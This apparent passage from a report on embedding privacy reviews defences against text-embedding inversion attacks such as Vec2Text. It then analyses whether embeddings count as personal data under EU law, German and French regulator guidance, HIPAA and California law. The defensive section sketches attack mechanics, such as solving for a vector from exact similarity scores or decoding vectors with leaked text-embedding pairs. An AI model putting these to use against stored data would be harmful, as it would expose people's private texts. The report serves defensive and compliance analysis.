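Morris and colleagues concluded that owners should protect embeddings the same way as raw text. Access control would have stopped the exposures in which anyone could read a database without a login. It doesn't stop the database operator, an employee with legitimate access or an intruder with a stolen password. Owners should also check that deleting a record removes its vector, since *Ghost Vectors* shows that a database may keep it.

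Limiting queries to the encoder makes Vec2Text harder to use, but once trained, the greedy version needs only about 50 queries per text, which a customer could easily spread over several days. A limit is useless if the attacker can download the encoder, and it doesn't affect attacks that use leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, such as the one in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*.

A search service can also return documents without their vectors, so that ordinary users have nothing to invert. It should withhold exact similarity scores too. Each score s gives an attacker one equation, q · x = s, where q is the query's embedding, which they know, and x is the document's. With scores for the same document from 768 sufficiently different queries, they can solve for all 768 numbers in x. Rounding the scores makes this harder. Anyone who breaks into the database can still copy the vectors.

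| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eguard | The GPT-2 attacks tried so far | Checking guesses; better attackers | Training for each encoder |
| Secret scaling | Attackers unaware of it | Anyone who rescales the vectors | Almost none |
| Secret rotation | Ready-made inversion models | Stolen keys, known pairs, matching of distances | Keeping the key safe |
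| Encrypting queries only | The server reading queries | Stored documents and vectors | Seconds per search, heavy traffic |
| Encrypting queries and documents | Inversion by anyone without the key | Anyone with the key | Seconds per search, missed results |
| Shadow queries | Recovery of most of the wording | Topics and facts in the queries | Ten vectors per document |
| Redaction | Direct recovery of removed words | Missed names, other clues, style | Searches for those words fail |
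| Access control | Outsiders without a login | Operators, insiders, stolen passwords | Administration |
| Query limits | Large-scale attacks on private encoders | Public encoders, attacks from leaked pairs | Delays for heavy users |
| Withholding vectors and scores | Inversion by ordinary users | Operators and intruders | Users can't reuse the vectors |

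## Are text embeddings personal data?

If an embedding is personal data, its holder needs a legal basis for keeping it and may have to delete it on request or report its theft. Under EU law, whether an embedding is personal data depends on the text it was made from and, as a judgment of September 2025 confirmed, on who holds it. An organisation that makes embeddings from personal texts and keeps the texts can hardly ever call the embeddings anonymous, but a company that receives only the embeddings sometimes can.

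### The test in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Applying the definition takes three steps:

1. The information has to relate to a person. Its content can provide the link, and so can the purpose for which someone uses it or its effect on the person. The vector of a page from a dishwasher manual relates to nobody, while the vector of a clinical note relates to the patient. It doesn't matter that people can't read a vector, because the definition covers information in any format.
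2. Someone has to be able to identify the person, either directly by name or indirectly by combining details.
3. The means of identification have to be reasonably likely to be used. Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the start of the GDPR, covers the means available to the holder or to another person. The relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology.

The Court of Justice of the EU explained the third step in *Breyer* (2016), a case about the IP addresses that German government websites recorded from their visitors. Only a visitor's internet provider could match an address to a name. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal ways to obtain the name, for example after a cyberattack. It added that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money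 and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

To identify a person from an embedding, the holder usually has to recover enough of the text from the vector and then work out whom the text is about. Someone who inverts the vector for "My knee hurts" still doesn't know whose knee it is. An embedding contains no more information than its text, so if the text would be anonymous in a company's hands, the vector alone would be too.

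Many records, though, store the vector with a customer number, file name or account name that can identify the person without any inversion. The vector is then information about a known person, so the success of reconstruction attacks hardly affects whether it is personal data.

### What *EDPS v SRB* decided

The most important recent judgment on the definition of personal data is the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could match to people. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, that nobody had told them their comments would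 be shared with Deloitte.

In *EDPS v SRB*, the court set aside the lower court's judgment, sent the case back and decided three points. First, the comments related to their authors simply because they expressed personal opinions, which are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them. Second, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the identifying details, isn't always personal data for everyone. If the recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. Third, the SRB's duty to inform people about recipients depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

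The first point applies to a lot of embedded text. A complaint, a product review or a forum post usually gives its writer's opinion, so it relates to the writer even if it is about something else. A clinical note relates to the patient it describes and probably also to the doctor whose judgment it records. The court was dealing with readable comments and didn't consider whether text still relates to a person after it is converted into numbers. Presumably it does, at least for a holder who can convert the numbers back.

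The comparison with Deloitte is limited because Deloitte could read every comment but didn't know who had written it, whereas an embedding hides the person only as far as it hides the content. The GDPR counts data as pseudonymised only if nobody can attribute it to a person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. If a note names the patient and anyone can download the encoder, the organisation isn't keeping any such information separate. Embedding the note is therefore not pseudonymisation in the legal sense, although replacing the name with a code first might be.

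In an earlier case, decided in 2023, the Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to an owner and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that makes it available to them. By the same reasoning, a company that can't invert its vectors might still be handling personal data when it passes them to a company that can. None of these judgments concerned embeddings, so applying them to vectors is a matter of interpretation.

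### What regulators say about vectors

German regulators have given the most specific guidance. In October 2025, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the federal and state regulators, published *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, which covers chatbots that look up passages in a vector database. It treats embedding personal documents and storing the results as processing that needs a legal basis. Under the guidance, an organisation must also check whether embedding still serves the purpose for which it collected the documents, because the vectors allow a new kind of search and are meant for use with a language model.

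The regulators add that people's rights to access, correction and deletion cover any personal data in the vector database. They consider these rights easier to implement there than in a language model, because each database entry has an address and the organisation can delete it individually. They also recommend separating different customers' or departments' data and limiting access by role.

This guidance doesn't settle whether a vector stored without its text is personal data. The Datenschutzkonferenz considered a system that one organisation runs entirely on its own premises, with each vector stored alongside its passage. That database would contain personal data even if the vectors were random numbers, because the passages contain it. The regulators note that dividing the system among several operators can raise further issues, but they don't examine a case where one operator has only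 vectors.

The Bavarian commissioner (BayLfD), who supervises the state's public bodies, comes closer to a direct answer in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*. The commissioner considers vectors made from personal data to be "regelmäßig" still personal data. In German legal writing, the word usually means "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. The commissioner reasons that a semantic similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying content. Public bodies must therefore prevent unauthorised access to the vector database and reconstruction of its contents.

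The argument about similarity search is good because it doesn't depend on inversion. Someone with the encoder can embed the phrase "suicidal thoughts", compare it with every stored vector and find the records most likely to mention them, without reconstructing any text. But the search doesn't reveal whose records they are. A Bavarian public body that made the vectors has the documents and can look up the names, whereas an outside company may not be able to. For that company, the BayLfD reasoning establishes what the vector is about but leaves open whether the person is identifiable.

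The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, covers retrieval systems more briefly in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025). The guidance tells EU institutions to test that such a system doesn't leak personal data from its collection of documents. It also advises them to ask what controls support a supplier's claim that a system processes no personal data before accepting it. This is sensible advice for anyone buying a vector database, but testing what a chatbot reveals in its answers doesn't determine whether the vectors behind it are personal data.

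### Guidance on trained models

Regulators have written more about whether a trained model contains personal data from its training texts than about whether embeddings contain personal data. Their guidance on models applies to embeddings only by analogy, because a model's parameters reflect millions of texts, while an embedding comes from a single text.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that an AI model can be anonymous but that authorities must decide case by case. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, summarises the conditions. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify people in the training data from the model's parameters, or that queries would extract their data. A model designed to provide information about people in its training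 data can't be anonymous.

The French regulator then sets out how to check. The provider considers what additional information an attacker could get, what it would cost and what current and emerging techniques can do. In most cases the provider then runs attacks, starting with the easiest. It has to consider people who might gain access without permission, and it can't assume that a model that resists one attack will resist another. Restricted access and contracts can reduce the risk, but they don't replace technical protection.

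A provider may also stop after the first successful attack and treat all the data as extractable. In one of the regulator's examples, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can either assume that the medical reports are equally exposed or run harder attacks to find out. An organisation that holds embeddings could make the same choice, and if it already plans to protect them like the original texts, it may have little reason to test them.

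CNIL warns that its criteria don't transfer automatically to other kinds of data. Some, such as the ratio of parameters to training texts, clearly shouldn't. But cost, time and available technology come from Recital 26, so they apply to vectors even if the rest of CNIL's criteria don't. These factors make ordinary vectors of short texts hard to treat as anonymous, since an attacker may need only about a cent's worth of queries to recover each text.

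In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, because it contains only fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Even if the argument holds for language models, it is weak for stored text embeddings, because Vec2Text has recovered even randomly assigned names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

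### A clinic and a database company

Suppose a clinic embeds 40,000 short consultation notes and sends the vectors to a database company, which searches them on the clinic's behalf. Each vector has a random record number. The clinic keeps the notes and the list that connects record numbers to patients. Many of the notes mention the patient's name, and anyone can download the encoder the clinic used.

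One view is that the vectors are personal data no matter who holds them. The best argument is that an embedding is the same note in another format. Saving a medical file in a different format doesn't make it anonymous, and the program for reading this format is at least partly available to everyone. A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. The company can't excuse itself by saying it lacks the skill to recover the notes, and patients don't lose protection because a regulator has an outdated idea of what attacks can do.

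The view that text embeddings are personal data for everyone who holds them is hard to reconcile with *EDPS v SRB*. In that case, the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the idea that pseudonymised data is always personal for everyone, and there is no obvious reason to treat vectors more strictly than readable comments with the names removed. The view works better as a starting assumption that the company can try to rebut, which is close to the Bavarian commissioner's position.

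A second view is that the answer depends on whether each holder can identify the people described. For the clinic, the vectors are personal data, because it can look up every record number. The company can download the encoder and try to reconstruct the notes. Some reconstructions will probably include names, so the vectors are likely to be personal data for the company too. If the clinic had removed names and other identifying details and used a private encoder, the company might learn that record 20,417 concerns a knee complaint but have no realistic way to find the patient.

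This view fits the case law best, but it has practical problems. Suppose a breach elsewhere exposes 1,000 of the clinic's notes along with their vectors. The company could then use the leaked pairs to learn to decode other vectors from the private encoder. The legal status of those other vectors might therefore change, even though the company had done nothing and might not know about the leak. Several vectors from one patient may also lie close together, and their combined details may identify the patient even if no single note would.

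There is also a dispute over which means of identifying people count. The clinic's contract can forbid the company to invert the vectors. *Breyer* excludes means that the law prohibits, but a contract isn't a law, and it doesn't bind an intruder. The French regulator's approach to models would take intruders into account. A narrower reading would consider only what the company, and anyone it might lawfully ask for help, is reasonably likely to do. That would make it much easier to call vectors anonymous, since most attackers in inversion research are thieves or dishonest operators.

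The third view is that vectors can become anonymous if the owner protects them and tests the protection. Recital 26 supports this view because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, and under the recital information can be anonymous even if identifying someone from it is possible, as long as it is unrealistic. This view also encourages good security, because the clinic has less reason to spend money on protecting its vectors if they will have the same legal status as plain text anyway.

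The difficulty is showing that the remaining risk is insignificant. Even if an attacker could identify only one patient in 10,000, that would be about four of the clinic's patients. For models, the EDPS considers that the likelihood must be insignificant for any person whose data is involved, so a low average isn't enough. The clinic would need to know how well attackers do on the most exposed notes, such as those about rare diseases. Few defences have been tested that thoroughly against attackers trained to defeat them.

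Even strong protection probably won't make the vectors anonymous for the clinic while it keeps the notes. Because the vectors have to remain searchable, the clinic can run a note through the same encoder and protection and use the result to find the note's record, even without the list of record numbers. This would change only if the clinic deleted the notes and kept the vectors, for instance to count how often certain complaints occur.

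| Who holds the vectors | Always personal | Depends on the holder | Anonymous after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic, with the notes | Personal | Personal | Personal |
| The company, notes with names, public encoder | Personal | Probably personal | Personal |
| The company, redacted notes, all realistic attacks fail | Personal | Not personal | Anonymous |
| Anyone who downloads the redacted vectors | Personal | Different for each person | Anonymous if the tests cover every likely attacker |

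In this case, where the notes contain names and the encoder is public, all three views lead to roughly the same conclusion. They differ once the clinic has removed the names and protected the vectors, though the second and third may still give the same answer for the company. The second and third views differ if the clinic publishes the vectors, because it then has to consider everyone who might download them, now or later.

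The clinic has to tell patients regardless of any of this, because under *EDPS v SRB* it must judge from its own side, and for the clinic the vectors are personal data. It should therefore name the database company, or at least that kind of recipient, in its privacy notice. It should also sign the contract that the GDPR requires with a processor, a company that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf. The court didn't decide whether a company that can't identify anyone is still a processor, but the clinic would take a large risk if it skipped the contract for that reason.

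### Deletion, access requests and breaches

A patient who has the right to have a note deleted normally has the same right over its vector, since the clinic can link the note to the vector. The clinic needs to know the record number and has to make sure the company erases the entry and any backups in due course. Hiding the entry from search results, as some databases do, isn't enough.

A clinic sometimes has to keep a patient's note but not its embedding. A law that requires doctors to keep medical records for ten years doesn't necessarily require them to keep a search index for as long. Deleting messages but keeping their embeddings is more dangerous, because the organisation may still be storing the same personal data. If so, its claim to have deleted that data would be false.

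Deletion is harder if the company has used the vectors to train another model, such as one that sorts notes by topic. The EDPS's position on generative AI is that an organisation has to erase a model based on a person's data only if the model contains that data or someone could use the model to infer it. Under the same approach, the company could usually keep a simple topic classifier, but it would probably have to erase an inversion model that had memorised the notes.

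A patient who makes an access request is entitled to a copy of their personal data. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about a credit agency that the copy must be faithful and intelligible. A list of 1,024 numbers is faithful but not intelligible. The clinic can provide the note, explain that it has also made a vector for searching, and name the company that stores the vector. It is less clear whether the clinic must also hand over the numbers. Most patients would have little use for them, but a patient's own expert could use them to check what an attacker might recover.

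If the patient writes to the company instead, it should normally pass the request to the clinic. A company that holds vectors for its own purposes, however, may not know which vector belongs to whom. The GDPR doesn't require the company to collect extra information just to answer a request, but the company must act if the person supplies enough to identify the data. The EDPS explains the equivalent rule for EU institutions. A patient could sometimes make a vector identifiable by supplying a copy of the note, which the company could embed and use to find the closest match.

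If an intruder copies the clinic's vectors from the company, the clinic has lost control of data that is personal from its point of view. The clinic must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the theft unless harm to the patients is unlikely, and must also tell the patients if the risk is high. The company must tell the clinic without undue delay. But if the company believes the vectors aren't personal data in its hands, it may think it has no such duty, so the contract should require it to report any theft of vectors.

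The risk depends on what the thief, rather than the company, can do with the stolen embeddings. Short notes with names, embedded with a public encoder, are at much greater risk than long documents. The GDPR lets an organisation avoid notifying the people affected by a breach if it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. An embedding from a public encoder doesn't meet that standard, because outsiders can get the encoder. The clinic should find out what its vectors reveal before sending them anywhere, because training an inversion model after a breach could use up most of the 72 hours allowed for reporting it to the regulator.

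A set of vectors might also seem anonymous when its owner releases it and become readable years later. In the equivalent case for models, CNIL says that extracting personal data can amount to a data breach, but that the provider isn't necessarily at fault if it tested the model properly, nobody could have foreseen the new attack and it responded correctly. An owner of embeddings would now find it hard to claim that an attack was a complete surprise, given the attacks already published.

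### Proposals to change or clarify the test

The EDPB adopted draft guidance on when data counts as anonymous, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 30 October. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace a 2014 opinion. Sidley describes the draft as adopting the relative approach of *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

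The 2014 opinion's three criteria were whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer new information about them. Embeddings do badly on all three because each vector corresponds to one text, texts by or about one person may have similar vectors, and a classifier can infer attributes from the vectors. A dataset that failed these criteria wasn't automatically personal data under the opinion, but its owner had to examine the risk of identification thoroughly.

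Under the new draft, information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an individual or if the individual isn't identifiable, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The vector of the dishwasher manual is anonymous for the first reason, while the protected vectors of the clinic's notes would have to be anonymous for the second. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) adds that organisations should document how they anonymised the data and periodically reassess the anonymisation as techniques improve. A clinic can do that with vectors in its own database, but reassessing a public dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

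Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that who receives genetic data isn't the only thing that matters. Keeping a dataset away from someone's relatives doesn't stop a recipient from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person. With embeddings, similarly, a company that has never received a patient's notes from another hospital might still find a leaked copy, embed it and match it to a stored vector.

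In November 2025, the European Commission proposed going further and changing the definition of personal data itself, as part of a package of amendments to several EU laws called the Digital Omnibus. Under its version of Article 4(1), information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In the clinic example, the vectors might then not be personal data for a database company that had no realistic way to invert them, even when it passed them to someone with better tools. This would clearly depart from the ruling on vehicle numbers.

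The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, argued that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states also opposed the change. Their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition.

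The legal definition of personal data could still change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states want new wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, the part of the test that matters most for vectors. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its position. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the package as a proposal on 17 November. The existing definition applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

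The Commission's proposal would also give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would require them to notify the regulator only if the risk to people is high. The estimate of what a thief could recover from stolen embeddings would then matter more, because an organisation that thought inversion was difficult might not report the theft.

### Health privacy and consumer law in the United States

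American law relies more on procedures for removing identifying details. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of this removal as legal rather than technical, since it takes the data outside privacy rules. Under the health privacy law HIPAA, an organisation can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates and record numbers, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

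Embedding a note doesn't remove the identifiers in it, so vectors of unedited notes shouldn't qualify under the first method. If the clinic removes the identifiers before it computes the embedding, the vector can't reveal more than the edited note, so the vector should qualify if the edited note does. The random record number also has to meet HIPAA's conditions for codes. The expert method considers the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the vector, alone or with other reasonably available information. That is narrower than the French regulator's approach to models, because an intruder isn't an anticipated recipient.

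HIPAA is stricter than *EDPS v SRB* in another respect. The US Department of Health and Human Services has said since 2016 that HIPAA covers a cloud company storing encrypted patient data even if the company doesn't have the key. A database company storing vectors of identifiable notes would therefore struggle to argue that HIPAA doesn't apply because it can't read them. The American clinic would need a contract with the company, as the European one does, but for a different reason. Under HIPAA, the company has duties because it stores patient data for the clinic, whereas in Europe it might escape some duties because it can't identify anyone.

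California's consumer privacy law generally leaves patient data to the health laws, but it covers many businesses that embed chat messages or customer complaints. Since 2025 it has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", and its examples include compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. Embeddings aren't on the list, but the list is open-ended and they fit the description well, so a business can hardly argue that a vector falls outside the law because it is only numbers.

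The business can still argue that its vectors are deidentified. It would have to show that nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer or link them to one. It must also take reasonable measures to keep them deidentified, promise publicly not to reidentify anyone and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. The word "infer" could matter a great deal for embeddings, because a vector isn't deidentified if the business can connect it to a customer's account and a classifier can estimate the customer's age from it, even if no attack can recover a word of the message.
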